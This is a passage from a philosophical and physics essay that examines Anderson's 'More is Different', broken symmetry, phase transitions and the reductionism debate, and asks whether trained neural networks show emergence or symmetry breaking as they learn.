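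The laws don't determine whether the magnet ends up pointing up or down, but a tiny disturbance can. Beekman and colleagues stress that the larger a symmetrical system is, the weaker the disturbance needed to decide its state. Suppose a stray field lowers the energy of every up spin by a millionth of kT and raises that of every down spin by the same amount. The field would hardly affect a single spin. But for a million spins at 0.5T<sub>c</sub>, it makes the up state about seven times as likely as the down state, and for ten million spins, about 200 million times as likely.

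### What the broken state adds

When someone pushes one end of a ruler, the other end moves too. Neither a single atom nor a gas of the same atoms has this rigidity, which Anderson traces to broken symmetry. The laws are the same at every point in space, but the atoms of a crystal form a regular pattern at particular points. Shifting the whole pattern takes no energy, because the laws are the same everywhere. Shifting one part relative to the rest does take energy, so the crystal responds to a push as a single body.

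Gradual distortions take very little energy, which makes slow waves possible. Mainwood uses a different model magnet to show this, one whose spins can point in any direction in a plane. Turning two neighbouring spins to an angle θ from each other takes an energy of J(1 − cos θ), where J is the strength of the interaction. A quarter-turn between two neighbours therefore takes J. If the same quarter-turn is spread over a row of spins in a hundred equal steps, it takes only about 0.012J in total, so longer waves need less energy.

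According to Goldstone's theorem, roughly stated, such waves occur whenever a system breaks a continuous symmetry, such as rotation by any angle. In crystals they are sound waves. The up-or-down magnet has none, because its spins have no directions between up and down to turn through.

These waves also provide a higher-level description. A physicist can work out how a struck crystal rings by following a few long waves and ignoring the individual atoms. Which waves are possible depends on the symmetry that the crystal has broken, which the same atoms leave unbroken in a gas. Mainwood thinks the best way to understand Anderson's claim that large systems have new properties is that the variables that make the system's behaviour simple are different from the ones that work for its parts.

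Superconductors, metals that carry electric current without resistance, have a less familiar kind of rigidity. Their electrons form pairs, and each pair has a quantum phase, which is an angle, like that of a clock hand. The laws are the same for every angle, but the pairs throughout the metal share one. If the phase changes gradually from place to place, a current flows. An ordinary current dies away as electrons scatter one by one, but this one stops only if the phase slips across the whole width of the wire, so it can circulate in a ring for years. Anderson remarks that an intelligent being made of gas, living on Jupiter, might find ordinary crystals more baffling than fluids that flow without friction.

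Broken symmetry does not account for every new state of matter. McKenzie writes that physicists once thought it could, but have since found some states, including those behind the quantum Hall effect, that have the same symmetry and still differ from one another.

### The physical ingredients

The calculation for the magnet depends on five features of the system. Anyone who applies it to another system, such as a neural network, needs to check which of these features that system has.

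- The parts are identical. Any spin can stand in for any other, so the single number m is enough to describe all of them.
- The symmetry is exact. Up and down have precisely the same energy, and in a large magnet even a very slight built-in preference would settle the outcome. Nature does distinguish very slightly between left and right, but Anderson says that this is too weak to affect ordinary matter.
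- There is an energy to minimise. More precisely, the magnet settles where its free energy is lowest, which is how the two stable states arise.
- The system is in thermal equilibrium. The odds of up against down in the calculation apply only once the spins have exchanged heat with their surroundings for long enough to settle. A large, cold magnet reaches equilibrium only among the mostly-up arrangements or only among the mostly-down ones, because it cannot cross the barrier between them.
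- The number of parts is very large. With 10 spins the magnet keeps flipping and the broken symmetry does not last, while even a small speck of iron contains more than 10¹⁵ atoms.

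## Does broken symmetry show that construction fails?

A large magnet behaves very differently from a few spins, but could anyone have worked out the difference from the laws of the spins? The answer depends on what "could" means. Construction can fail in three ways:

- Practical failure: the laws fix the answer, but the calculation is too hard for anyone to carry out.
- Conceptual failure: nobody can get from the laws to the answer without concepts that the laws do not contain, such as "crystal" or "magnetisation", and that people learn by studying large bodies.
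- Failure in principle: no calculation from the laws would give the answer, even with unlimited time and the right concepts.

In the card game patience, construction fails only in practice, since a player with unlimited time could count the winnable deals. Anderson's evidence about matter includes the delay in explaining superconductivity and a challenge to his readers about ammonia.

### Thirty years to explain superconductivity

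Experimenters discovered superconductivity in 1911, and John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained it in 1957. Anderson points out that physicists already had every fundamental law they needed 30 years earlier. These were the laws of quantum mechanics, essentially complete by the late 1920s.

Some of the best physicists of the period had tried and failed to explain superconductivity, so the delay is strong evidence that construction fails in practice. They already knew what superconductors do and only had to explain it, while a constructionist is supposed to predict what large bodies do.

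In the 1957 theory, a moving electron pulls the metal's positive ions slightly towards it. The ions are heavy and slow to spring back, so the electron leaves behind a trail of extra positive charge that attracts a second electron. At low temperatures this weak attraction binds electrons into pairs. The binding energy is proportional to e^(−1/g), where g is the strength of the attraction.

This formula helps explain why the problem was so hard. Physicists usually handle a weak force by starting from the system without it and adding corrections in proportion to g, g², g³ and so on. For e^(−1/g), all of these corrections are zero. Someone who started with an ordinary metal and added them one by one would never arrive at a superconductor. Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer had to guess the form of the new state and then show that it had less energy.

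Their theory was still a derivation from known laws. Ellis (2020), in *On Effective Field Theories and Emergence*, quotes Anderson's 2001 remark that the theory "made not the slightest change" to the fundamental laws. Once physicists had the idea of pairing, they could also use it to make predictions. In 2017 theorists calculated that a compound of lanthanum and hydrogen would superconduct at about 280 kelvin under very high pressure, and within two years experimenters found that it superconducts at about 250 kelvin.

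The delay therefore shows that physicists needed a new concept to find the derivation, but not that the concept couldn't be derived from the laws, which accurately describe electrons, ions and the forces between them.

### Ammonia without the pyramid

Anderson challenges his readers to start from quantum mechanics and predict ammonia's inversion "without going through the stage of using the unsymmetrical pyramidal structure". Needing that structure is odd, because no stationary state of ammonia is pyramidal.

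In principle, someone could meet the challenge by brute force. An ammonia molecule consists of four nuclei and ten electrons, and quantum mechanics provides an equation for the energies they can have, without assuming that the nuclei form a pyramid. Some of these energies come in closely spaced pairs, and the gap within a pair, divided by Planck's constant, is the inversion frequency.

Chemists usually use the Born–Oppenheimer approximation, which relies on nuclei being thousands of times heavier than electrons. They treat the nuclei as fixed, calculate the energy of the electrons around them, and repeat this for other arrangements of the nuclei. The energy is lowest for the pyramid and its mirror image, and the barrier between the two determines how fast the molecule inverts. So chemists do use the pyramid as a step in working out the molecule's behavior, as Anderson expected, but they can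 calculate its shape from the laws of physics without having to learn it from experiments.

Anderson's other example is the atomic nucleus. Until about 1950, he says, physicists thought of it as a featureless ball. Then they realised that a nucleus can be shaped like an American football or a plate, which affects its possible energies. This took no new laws, only "an inspiration" from everyday intuition. A handful of particles has no exact shape, and the idea of shape becomes exact only as their number goes to infinity. Anderson concludes that someone with just the laws and a computer would have to do "two impossible things": solve a problem with infinitely many bodies, then apply the result to a finite nucleus.

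A computer can skip both steps and simulate the finite system directly. Mainwood cites simulations of model magnets with only ten spins along each side, which came very close to the theoretical results for an infinite magnet. The person running the simulation does need some idea of what to look for, because it isn't obvious from a list of a thousand ups and downs that they should take the average. *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Quantum Systems* (Landsman, 2013) similarly points out that physicists studying quantum systems choose which quantities to follow with the large-scale theory already in mind.

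Mainwood also gives the reductionist's answer, which is that someone with unlimited computing power could follow the exact motion of every particle and then define whatever variables make that motion simplest. The definitions might be infinitely long, so conceptual failure remains a real obstacle for human physicists, but an unlimited calculator could get around it.

### The dispute over infinity

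Anderson writes that, for large systems, it is "not only convenient but essential" to recognise that matter undergoes mathematically sharp phase transitions. This seems to offer a route to failure in principle:

1. In the standard theory, a phase transition is a singularity, such as a kink or a jump, in the free energy or in quantities that physicists calculate from it.
2. The free energy of a finite system comes from adding up one smooth term for each possible arrangement of its parts. A finite sum of smooth terms is smooth, so it has no singularity.
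3. Every real body has a finite number of parts.
4. Yet real water boils and real iron becomes magnetic.

The laws, applied to the actual number of atoms, seem unable to produce what everyone observes. At a meeting in 1937, the physicist Hendrik Kramers called a vote on whether an infinite system was needed, though Mainwood says nobody recorded the result. Norton, in *Confusions over Reduction and Emergence in the Physics of Phase Transitions*, warns against taking the idea literally, because if only infinite systems had phase transitions, seeing ice melt would refute the atomic theory of matter.

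In *Less is Different*, Butterfield (2011) argues that emergence and reduction are compatible. He defines emergence as behaviour that is novel and robust relative to the parts or to smaller systems, and reduction as deduction. Physicists can deduce sharp transitions from the laws of the parts by letting the number of parts, N, go to infinity. A weaker but still striking novelty appears at finite N, and he holds that only this weaker kind is physically real.

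His example is a magnet in a field that gradually changes direction. To change a single spin's average from −0.9 to +0.9, the field's energy must go from about −1.5kT to +1.5kT. For the mean-field magnet with 1,000 spins at half its critical temperature, a change from −0.002kT to +0.002kT is enough, given time to reach equilibrium. With 10²² spins, the range is too narrow for any instrument to distinguish the change from a jump. A true jump occurs only in an infinite magnet, which is an excellent approximation to a large one.

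Mainwood accordingly proposes that a finite system has a phase transition if the free energy of its infinite counterpart has a singularity. This seems to make the boiling of a kettle depend on an imaginary, infinite kettle. Mainwood replies that everything that makes it true that the kettle boils is in the real kettle, and that the infinite one is a concise way of describing it. He compares this to the philosopher David Lewis describing Buenos Aires to an Australian as a Spanish-speaking Sydney. The definition also implies that four spins in a square can have a phase transition. Mainwood is willing to accept this, but says that one could add a vague minimum size. Butterfield doesn't mind the vagueness, since "boil" is already a vague word.

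Broken symmetry poses a harder problem, which Fraser (2016) sets out in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Finite Systems*. A finite system has only one equilibrium state, which has all the symmetry of the laws. Without a field, a finite magnet's average magnetisation is therefore exactly zero, however large the magnet is. Zero doesn't approximate a magnetisation of 0.96 in the way that a steep curve can approximate a jump.

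Fraser's solution is to look beyond the average to the full equilibrium state, which assigns a probability to every arrangement of the spins. In a large, cold magnet, this distribution has two peaks, one for mostly up and one for mostly down. The average of the two is zero, but the magnet is almost always near one peak or the other, and it stays there for longer than anyone could watch. An infinite magnet would stay there forever. Fraser compares using an infinite magnet to treating a long charged wire as infinitely long when calculating the electric field near it. The calculation works well even though real wires are finite.

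Landsman considers quantum magnets, whose lowest-energy state is typically a superposition of mostly up and mostly down. The next state has slightly more energy, and this gap shrinks exponentially as the magnet grows. In a large magnet, almost any lopsided disturbance outweighs the gap and pushes the lowest state towards mostly up or mostly down. Landsman concludes that, strictly speaking, spontaneous symmetry breaking does not exist. Small systems keep their symmetry, real disturbances break it in large ones, and infinite systems do not exist. He accepts that the result is novel only in the psychological sense of being unexpected.

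The finite account still has gaps. Fraser knew of no proof that the two humps also occur in finite quantum systems. *Emergent phenomena in Nature* (van de Ven, 2022) discusses a standard approach that defines a phase transition by the number of equilibrium states. A finite quantum system always has exactly one, so the number doesn't indicate a transition building up as the system grows. These gaps don't show that anything is impossible to derive.

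Norton thinks much of the dispute comes from two meanings of "level". Philosophers tend to divide science by theory, and ask whether thermodynamics follows from the statistical mechanics of molecules. Norton says it does for phase transitions. Condensed-matter physicists tend to divide science by scale, and ask whether the behaviour of many molecules follows from that of a few. Sometimes it does, as with the pressure of an ideal gas, which is the average pressure from one molecule times the number of molecules. For phase transitions it doesn't, and Norton reads Anderson's essay as describing this failure.

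Norton's distinction exposes a gap in Anderson's argument. Anderson's evidence is that nobody can simply extrapolate from a few particles to many. But a constructionist can instead apply the laws directly to the many particles. Fraser describes a proof by Rudolf Peierls that derives broken symmetry from the laws of the parts in a flat grid of spins. The proof shows that if the spins around the edge are fixed as up, then at low enough temperatures the spin in the middle is more likely to be up than down, however large the grid.

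### Weinberg's arrows

The particle physicist Steven Weinberg became Anderson's best-known opponent. In the late 1980s he campaigned for the Superconducting Super Collider, an accelerator that Anderson opposed and Congress cancelled in 1993. Mainwood quotes Weinberg's main argument, from 1987, which is that when scientists ask why a general truth holds, the answer lies partly in other general truths. Weinberg pictures these explanations as arrows that "seem to converge on a common source", and says that anyone who keeps asking why, "like an unpleasant child", ends up at the very small.

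Superconductors fit this picture. The current persists because the electrons are paired, they pair because they disturb the ions, and they disturb the ions because opposite charges attract. Each explanation is closer to the fundamental laws than the last, even though physicists took 30 years to find these explanations.

Weinberg's arrows support the reductionist hypothesis, which Anderson accepts, but not the constructionist hypothesis, because the laws can explain a phenomenon even if nobody could have predicted it from them. Anderson was more interested in whether the laws help people who study large bodies. He wrote that the more particle physicists discover about the laws, "the less relevance they seem to have" to the problems of other sciences.

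Two of Anderson's allies, Robert Laughlin and David Pines, challenged the arrows themselves. They argued that some large-scale properties are "protected", meaning they stay the same when the microscopic details change. Mainwood's best examples are critical exponents. Just below the critical temperature, a magnet's magnetisation is proportional to (1 − T/T<sub>c</sub>)^β. β is about 0.33 for a whole class of three-dimensional materials, including beta-brass, an alloy whose order parameter measures how regularly copper and zinc atoms alternate. Changing the forces between the atoms changes the critical temperature but not β, so it would be strange to say those particular forces explain the value of β.

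Mainwood considers this only a limited victory over Weinberg. Few quantities are protected, and Weinberg could still ask why a material has the order parameter it has, and the answer might depend on its atoms. Protection also makes construction easier in one respect, because a physicist can calculate the correct exponent for real brass from a very crude model. Norton counts such calculations as successful reductions.

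### Ellis against Luu and Meißner

The mathematician George Ellis does argue that construction fails in principle. He defends strong emergence, the idea that a large system has properties that nobody could deduce, even in principle, from truths about its parts. He is replying to the physicists Thomas Luu and Ulf-G. Meißner, who argued in 2019 that effective field theories rule this out. An effective field theory describes a system using only the variables that matter at a certain scale, with a systematic way of adding corrections.

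Ellis's argument from broken symmetry runs roughly as follows:

1. The microscopic laws have a symmetry. They are the same at every point in space, for example.
2. Physicists get from the microscopic to the large-scale description by averaging over details, and ordinary averaging treats every point alike.
3. The large-scale description must therefore have the same symmetry.
4. A crystal doesn't have it. To get the right answer, physicists have to add something to the microscopic theory that breaks the symmetry, and they know what to add only because they have already seen the crystal.

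They add phonons, packets of vibration that behave like particles and exist only because the crystal does. Ellis admits this is an "indicative argument" rather than a formal proof, but he is confident that one would confirm it.

Luu and Meißner (2020) reply in *Misconceptions on Effective Field Theories and spontaneous symmetry breaking* and call it an egregious error to say that effective field theories cannot handle broken symmetry. Such theories use the waves that Goldstone's theorem predicts as their variables. The corresponding particles are pions in nuclear physics and phonons in crystals. Physicists can measure how strongly phonons and electrons interact or, in principle, calculate it from the theory of electrons and light. By 2024 there was a book on the subject, *Effective Field Theory for Spontaneously Broken Symmetry*.

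Luu and Meißner have the stronger argument. Ellis's first step is about laws, but a crystal is a state, and symmetrical laws can have lopsided solutions, like the up and down states of a magnet. Averaging over a state that is already lopsided gives a lopsided result. Ellis himself says that atoms form a crystal by minimising their energy according to the microscopic laws, and that this step is only weak emergence, which one could deduce in principle. If so, one could also deduce the crystal first and then add the phonons.

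Ellis makes a stronger case for conceptual failure. He says that physicists lack the right concepts, not computing power, and that they justify the link between small and large scales after they know the answer. He quotes the physicist Anthony Leggett, who called the supposed derivations of solid-state physics from microscopic principles "almost all bogus". Leggett's example was Ohm's law, which nobody had derived without assumptions they would hardly have made unless they knew the result. Ellis also quotes Laughlin, who used to set his graduate students an exam requiring them to deduce superfluidity, flow without friction, from first principles, knowing they would fail. Even Luu and Meißner begin constructing an effective field theory by choosing variables to suit the large-scale phenomenon.

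Luu and Meißner had challenged believers in strong emergence to make a testable prediction. Ellis predicted that Luu, Meißner and their colleagues would not be able to derive the measured properties of superconductivity. Luu and Meißner concede that no effective field theory yet accounts for high-temperature superconductors, which the 1957 theory doesn't explain. But Ellis's prediction can't settle the matter, because physicists would also fail if the derivation were merely too hard. Luu and Meißner themselves say that a deduction may be possible in principle but impossible in practice.

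### Lattices that contain a computer

Two mathematical results come much closer to showing that construction fails in principle. Both build on Alan Turing's 1936 discovery that no method can tell, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. Running a program answers the question only if it stops, because a program still running after a billion steps may stop later or never.

In *More Really Is Different* (2009), Mile Gu, Christian Weedbrook, Álvaro Perales and Michael Nielsen studied infinite grids of up-or-down spins with a repeating pattern of interactions. They showed how to choose the interactions so that the lowest-energy arrangement of the spins records a computation, with each row representing the next step, so questions about the whole grid become questions about what a program does in the long run. They proved that no single method can work out certain large-scale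 properties, including the magnetisation, for every such grid from its interactions.

Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved a similar result for quantum materials in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (2015). The spectral gap is the least energy that can raise a material out of its lowest-energy state. Some materials have a gap, while others can absorb energy in arbitrarily small amounts. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf constructed a family of infinite, two-dimensional grids of particles in which only neighbours interact. Whether a grid has a gap depends on whether a certain program ever stops, so no general method can decide this for every grid.

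These theorems rule out a single method that works for every grid. Many particular grids can still be easy to solve, and the ordinary magnet is one example. The theorems are also consistent with the reductionist hypothesis, because the interactions still determine whether each grid has a gap.

Both results require an infinite grid. A finite grid of N two-way spins has 2^N arrangements (about 10³⁰ for 100 spins), and a computer with enough time could compare all their energies. For a finite quantum grid, a computer could likewise calculate the lowest energies to any desired accuracy. A finite grid also has room for only a limited number of a program's steps, and Turing's result depends on having no such limit.

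Landsman quotes a relevant principle from the philosopher John Earman, that an effect isn't physically genuine if it disappears when one removes the idealisation. The impossibility disappears for finite grids, but the problem can still be very hard. In Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf's family, a grid can appear to have no gap at every size anyone has checked, yet have one at a larger size. There is no general method for working out that size in advance.

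In both proofs, the difficulty comes from the computer that the mathematicians built into the grid, not from broken symmetry. The mean-field magnet breaks a symmetry, yet a few lines of algebra solve it.

### How much the 1972 argument supports

Anderson gives good evidence that construction fails in practice. His evidence also supports conceptual failure in a limited sense, since physicists needed ideas such as pairing and the shape of a nucleus before they could find the derivations. It doesn't show that construction fails in principle. Anderson's wording is mostly consistent with this. He says that the shape of the nucleus "would have been extremely difficult to derive", and that physicists now understand the role of broken symmetry in inert matter, "at least in principle".

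Broken symmetry also helps explain why construction fails in practice. It changes which variables make a body's behaviour simple. Mainwood points out that the laws of the parts determine the new variables, but there is no practical, general way to find them from those laws.

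## What plays the part of the fundamental laws in a trained neural network?

Anderson's argument requires a lower level with simple laws. For a magnet, these are the rules for how spins affect one another. A neural network has three sets of rules that could play the same part: the arithmetic that turns a prompt into an output, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, and the architecture, which specifies how the units connect.

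### Rules and weights

Engineers know a neural network's arithmetic completely. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, quotes Anthropic researchers who say they understand the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but not why it leads to the behaviour they see. An untrained network follows the same arithmetic and produces gibberish, so the arithmetic alone can't explain what a trained one does.

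The training rule is just as short. If θ stands for all the weights and L for the average penalty on the training data, the basic version is:

new θ = old θ − η∇L

Here ∇L is the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that raises the penalty fastest, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list the training rule as one of four ingredients, along with the architecture, the objective and the data. Physicists had to infer the laws of motion from observation, but engineers write a network's "equations of motion" themselves and can record every weight at every step. Simon and colleagues therefore think networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because anything about them is hidden.

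The weights are harder to classify. While a network answers a prompt, they stay fixed and control how strongly one unit affects another, like the interaction strength in a magnet. During training they change, as the magnet's spins do.

| | Magnet | Network answering a prompt | Network in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | spins | outputs of the units | weights |
| What stays fixed | interaction strength | weights, architecture | training rule, objective, architecture |
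| What comes from outside | heat, stray fields | prompt | training data |
| Large-scale result | magnetisation | text | abilities |

In the simple magnet, one interaction strength applies to every pair of spins. A language model has billions of different weights, and nobody chose them. They are a state that training produced, so counting them among the laws would be misleading. Because its weights differ, a trained network is more like Anderson's information-carrying structures, such as DNA, than an ordinary crystal, since the elements of those structures can vary from one "cell" to the next.

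### One program, two datasets

A model with a single weight is enough to show how much depends on the data. Suppose its only job is to predict whether "mat" or "sofa" comes after "The cat is on the". It gives "mat" the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), so a weight of zero means even odds. If "mat" is the right answer in a fraction q of the training examples, the gradient of the average penalty is p − q, and the training rule becomes:

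new w = old w − η(p − q)

The weight rises while p is below q, falls while p is above q, and settles where they are equal, at w = ln(q/(1 − q)). If "mat" is right nine times in ten, the weight ends up at about 2.2. If "mat" is right one time in ten, the same program produces a weight of about −2.2, and the model gives "sofa" the higher probability.

The magnet's equation determines the size of the magnetisation at any temperature and leaves open only whether it points up or down. The equation for w can't be solved without q, which comes from the text.

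Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the same kind of experiment at full size in *Introducing talkie*. They trained talkie, a language model with 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Its modern counterpart, talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base*, has the same architecture and was trained on the same number of tokens of recent web text.

Talkie did worse on tests of knowledge, though removing the questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. In a separate test, the researchers gave pairs of old-text and web-text models a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write new ones. The old-text models did far worse, and their only correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to an example, such as changing a plus sign to a minus to turn a cipher's encoding function into a decoding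 function.

Some of the difference comes from the quality of the data. Old books and newspapers exist only on paper, and ordinary scanning software makes many mistakes when transcribing them. For the same amount of computing, models trained on the software's transcriptions performed only 30 per cent as well as models trained on human ones. The filter meant to remove later material also let some through, so talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Nobody could have learned about either problem from the training rule.

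Talkie and its twin performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy. That may be because they share an architecture and a training rule, or because both datasets contain plenty of ordinary English and numbers. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

A wider comparison suggests that architecture matters less than data, at least for how well a model's skill carries over from one kind of text to another. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints saved during the training of many models. They plotted each checkpoint's loss on one body of text against its loss on other texts and on test questions. Changing the training data shifted the resulting curve substantially, but changing the number of weights or replacing Llama with Mamba, which has a very different architecture, hardly moved it. Architecture can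 still affect how much computing a model needs to reach a given point on the curve.

The final weights can also be very sensitive to the random starting weights. Havlík cites a 2021 finding that changing one starting weight by 10⁻¹⁰ can have the same effect as drawing all of them afresh. Yet models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues started from different random weights fell on the same curve if they had learned from the same data, so the broad pattern of their performance didn't depend on the random start.

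A fair test of construction for neural networks has to include the dataset and the starting weights as well as the training rules. The rules alone don't contain the data, so failing to derive a fact about the United Nations from them would show only that information was missing. Anderson's claim is interesting because the laws of electrons and ions do determine how a superconductor behaves, and physicists still needed decades to work it out. The rules, dataset and starting weights together determine the trained network, and the test is whether anyone can work out from them what it will do.

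### Running a network and predicting it

In one sense, anyone can work out a trained network's behaviour from its fundamental laws, because they can run the program. This is the most serious difference between networks and matter. No computer can follow the 10²² atoms of a magnet one by one, but a network is already a calculation, so running it requires no idealisation like Anderson's infinitely many bodies. As Havlík notes, a network with fixed weights in theory always gives the same output for the same input. Chatbots vary their answers because a program picks tokens at random, and because computers can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next.

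But reproducing a behaviour is different from deriving it in advance or understanding it. Reproducing it only requires running the network or an exact copy. Deriving it in advance requires working out what the network will do from the rules, the data and the starting weights, without training it. Understanding it requires knowing why the network behaves as it does, well enough to predict what it would do in other cases.

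The Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead, shows that someone can reproduce a system's behaviour without being able to explain it. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives only if two or three are. One pattern of five live cells, the R pentomino, grows into a large, irregular mess. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) asks whether it will grow forever, and says that as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out is to run it. It stops growing after 1,103 steps. Someone could get this result by applying the rules by hand on squared paper and still not know why the growth lasts 1,103 steps rather than 50.

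Bedau calls a large-scale state weakly emergent if it can be derived from a system's rules and external conditions, but only by simulation. Even someone with ideal powers of calculation would have to go through the steps, though faster than we can. External conditions include anything that enters the system from outside, so training data would count. Bedau treats a simulation as a kind of derivation, but he adds that it may be too detailed for anyone to take in or understand.

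Havlík thinks that networks fit this definition. He says there is no analytical way to infer a model's abilities from its neurons or its training data, and that the only way to find out is to train the model. This isn't true of every network. The final weight of the mat-and-sofa model follows from a line of algebra, and Simon and colleagues describe larger networks whose learning mathematicians can solve exactly. Nobody has proved that training is the only way to find out what a large language model can do. Simon and colleagues expect a theory that starts from first principles and predicts averages, such as overall performance, rather than every detail. But they admit that engineers still find training methods largely by trial and error.

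Anderson denied that people can derive the behaviour of large systems in advance, or understand it from the lower-level laws alone, though he thought research at the higher level could provide that understanding. He had no reason to deny that the behaviour can be reproduced. Anyone can grow a salt crystal by letting salt water evaporate, but this doesn't show that they could have predicted the crystal from the laws of its atoms. Running a network is like growing the crystal, so computers' ability to do it exactly doesn't refute him.

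Researchers have the advantage that they can repeat and measure a run as often as they like. But each run tests only one prompt, and a claim that a model cannot do something applies to every possible prompt. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens, far more than anyone could try. A complete record of even one run would not help much. A model the size of talkie does roughly 26 billion multiplications and additions for each token, and an accurate list of them would explain nothing to a human reader.

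### Structure from inside and outside

Anderson's main examples, such as crystals and superconductors, get their structure from the interactions of their own parts. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, call this "knowledge-out" emergence, in which many simple, nearly identical parts follow simple rules and produce something complex. They class language models, along with organisms, brains and economies, as cases of "knowledge-in" emergence, in which a system draws its structure from a complex environment.

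They consider trained abilities weaker candidates for emergence, mainly because training aims at them. Quartz that forms under high pressure gains the ability to turn pressure into voltage, although nobody designed or selected it to do so, whereas developers train a language model to produce particular kinds of output. The other main reason is that training adjusts every weight separately, so the structure may have come in piece by piece. A photograph is an extreme example. Its dots are simple, alike and don't interact, and the face in it comes entirely from the person who sat for the camera. Krakauer and colleagues describe a similar limiting case for language models, in which a model matches every detail of its environment and neither forms nor needs a simplified internal model.

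They don't think training rules out emergence. They ask for evidence from inside the network that a simpler, large-scale description governs what it does, because a network could give good answers with or without one.

A history of training or selection can't by itself rule out emergent behaviour in a system. Evolution also shaped organisms for particular results, part by part, and nobody concludes that a flock of birds has no emergent behaviour. Krakauer and colleagues agree, and they list flocking as an example of knowledge-in emergence. Evolution gave each bird a tendency to keep its distance from its neighbours, match their direction and stay close to the group. The flock's movement comes from the birds' interactions, and no bird has a plan for it.

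But training is more directed than evolution. Grzankowski and colleagues draw a mathematical parallel between natural selection and a simple learner that tries responses at random and becomes more likely to repeat the successful ones. The same process describes both if each response is treated as a type of organism and its probability as that type's share of the population. In the first stage of training a language model, the program instead calculates which way to move each weight. This is closer to the piece-by-piece adjustment that worries Krakauer and colleagues.

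Talkie, at least, can't contain a full copy of its training data. It has one weight for every 20 tokens of training text, and a weight stored in 16 bits can take only 65,536 values, far fewer than the number of possible 20-token passages of English. The model must have discarded or compressed most of the text. It could have compressed the text into a few general principles or into a vast collection of narrow tricks.

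People may rely on narrow tricks too. Kilov (2026) argues in *Emergence is Overrated* that human expertise consists mostly of patterns learned for particular situations. Chess experts remember positions from real games much better than beginners do, but most of that advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. In one experiment, participants read about a general who split up his army to attack a fortress from several sides, then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with radiation without harming the healthy tissue around it. Only three of 15 thought of aiming several weak rays from different directions. In another experiment, the researchers told participants to use the story, and all of them solved the problem.

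Kilov concludes that if such expertise counts as intelligence in people, a machine made of millions of specialised parts could be intelligent too. His evidence makes it hard to demand more of a machine than of a surgeon or a chess master. But it doesn't show that either kind of skill is emergent, and someone could use it to argue that less of human skill is emergent than people think. Kilov also accepts that scientists sometimes apply one principle across very different fields.

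### Why stop at tokens?

Someone who says a model is "just" predicting tokens has chosen one of several low-level descriptions. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that the same hard-nosed attitude leads down to number crunching. One could go further, to the voltages in the computer's chips. Anyone who stops at tokens has to give a reason that doesn't also justify moving up to a higher-level description.

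The training objective fails this test, because later training in answering questions has an objective too. One could object instead that "number crunching" explains too little because it applies equally to a chatbot and a weather forecast, but a similar objection applies to "next-token prediction". Grzankowski and colleagues imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so that can't be why the first knows about famous pitchers of the 1970s and not about whisking eggs. In a real case, the old-text and web-text models all predict tokens, but the web-text models are far better at Python.

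A low-level description can distinguish these models if it includes their weights. Shanahan notes that it's easier to say ChatGPT "thinks" someone wrote a certain paper than to say that its weights predispose it to produce one string of text in response to another. He allows "thinks" only as a loose way of speaking. The statement about weights is safer, but it covers a single prompt, so describing the model's behaviour this way would require a separate statement for every prompt.

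Grzankowski and colleagues compare the "just" view to the gene's-eye view of evolution, which holds that natural selection acts only on genes. They object that genes also have to work together in a genome, and that it is whole organisms that live, compete and reproduce. Similarly, they say, a model builds a paragraph one token at a time, but that doesn't explain why the paragraph makes sense. They point to attention heads, the parts of a network that relate each token to many earlier ones, as a sign that the models have learned larger structures. This is weak evidence, because attention heads are part of the architecture, so an untrained network has them too. To find learned structures, researchers have to look at what the heads do after training.

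Someone can consistently accept the whole regress and say that a chatbot predicts tokens, crunches numbers and moves electrons, all of which is true. But they can then no longer treat token prediction as what the model *really* does, and they still need an argument that a system with these descriptions lacks some ability. People who prefer higher-level descriptions also have to say where they stop. A model that gives good advice is an adviser in some sense, but calling it a friend requires further evidence.

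## Do neural networks break symmetries as they learn?

Anderson took his best-developed evidence from broken symmetry, and neural networks have symmetries too. All the units in a layer follow the same rule, so swapping two of them, along with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged, a property called permutation symmetry. Yet in a trained network, the units in a layer usually have different roles. Physicists who study learning use the term "specialisation" for the point at which these roles begin to differ, and many treat it as a case of broken symmetry.

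### Why identical units stay identical

A small network might have one input, x, and two units. Each unit multiplies x by its own weight and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Engineers call this a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The network adds the two outputs. Its task is to give the size of x without the sign, so it should output 3 for both 3 and −3. Weights of 1 and −1 do this perfectly, because one unit handles positive inputs and the other handles negative ones. Weights of −1 and 1 work just as well.

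Suppose both weights start at 0.2 and the training examples are x = 1 and x = −1. For x = 1 the network outputs 0.4 instead of 1, so the training rule raises both weights. It raises them by the same amount because the two units are identical. For x = −1 both units output zero, and a slight change to either weight would not affect that, so the rule does not change them. Both weights rise to 0.5 and stop. The network then gets every positive input right and outputs zero for every negative one, however long training continues.

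If the weights start at 0.2 and −0.2 instead, they end up at 1 and −1, and the network solves the task. The starting weights must differ for the units to learn to handle different inputs, but a difference doesn't guarantee success. Weights of 0.3 and 0.1 end up at 0.6 and 0.4, and the network still fails for negative inputs.

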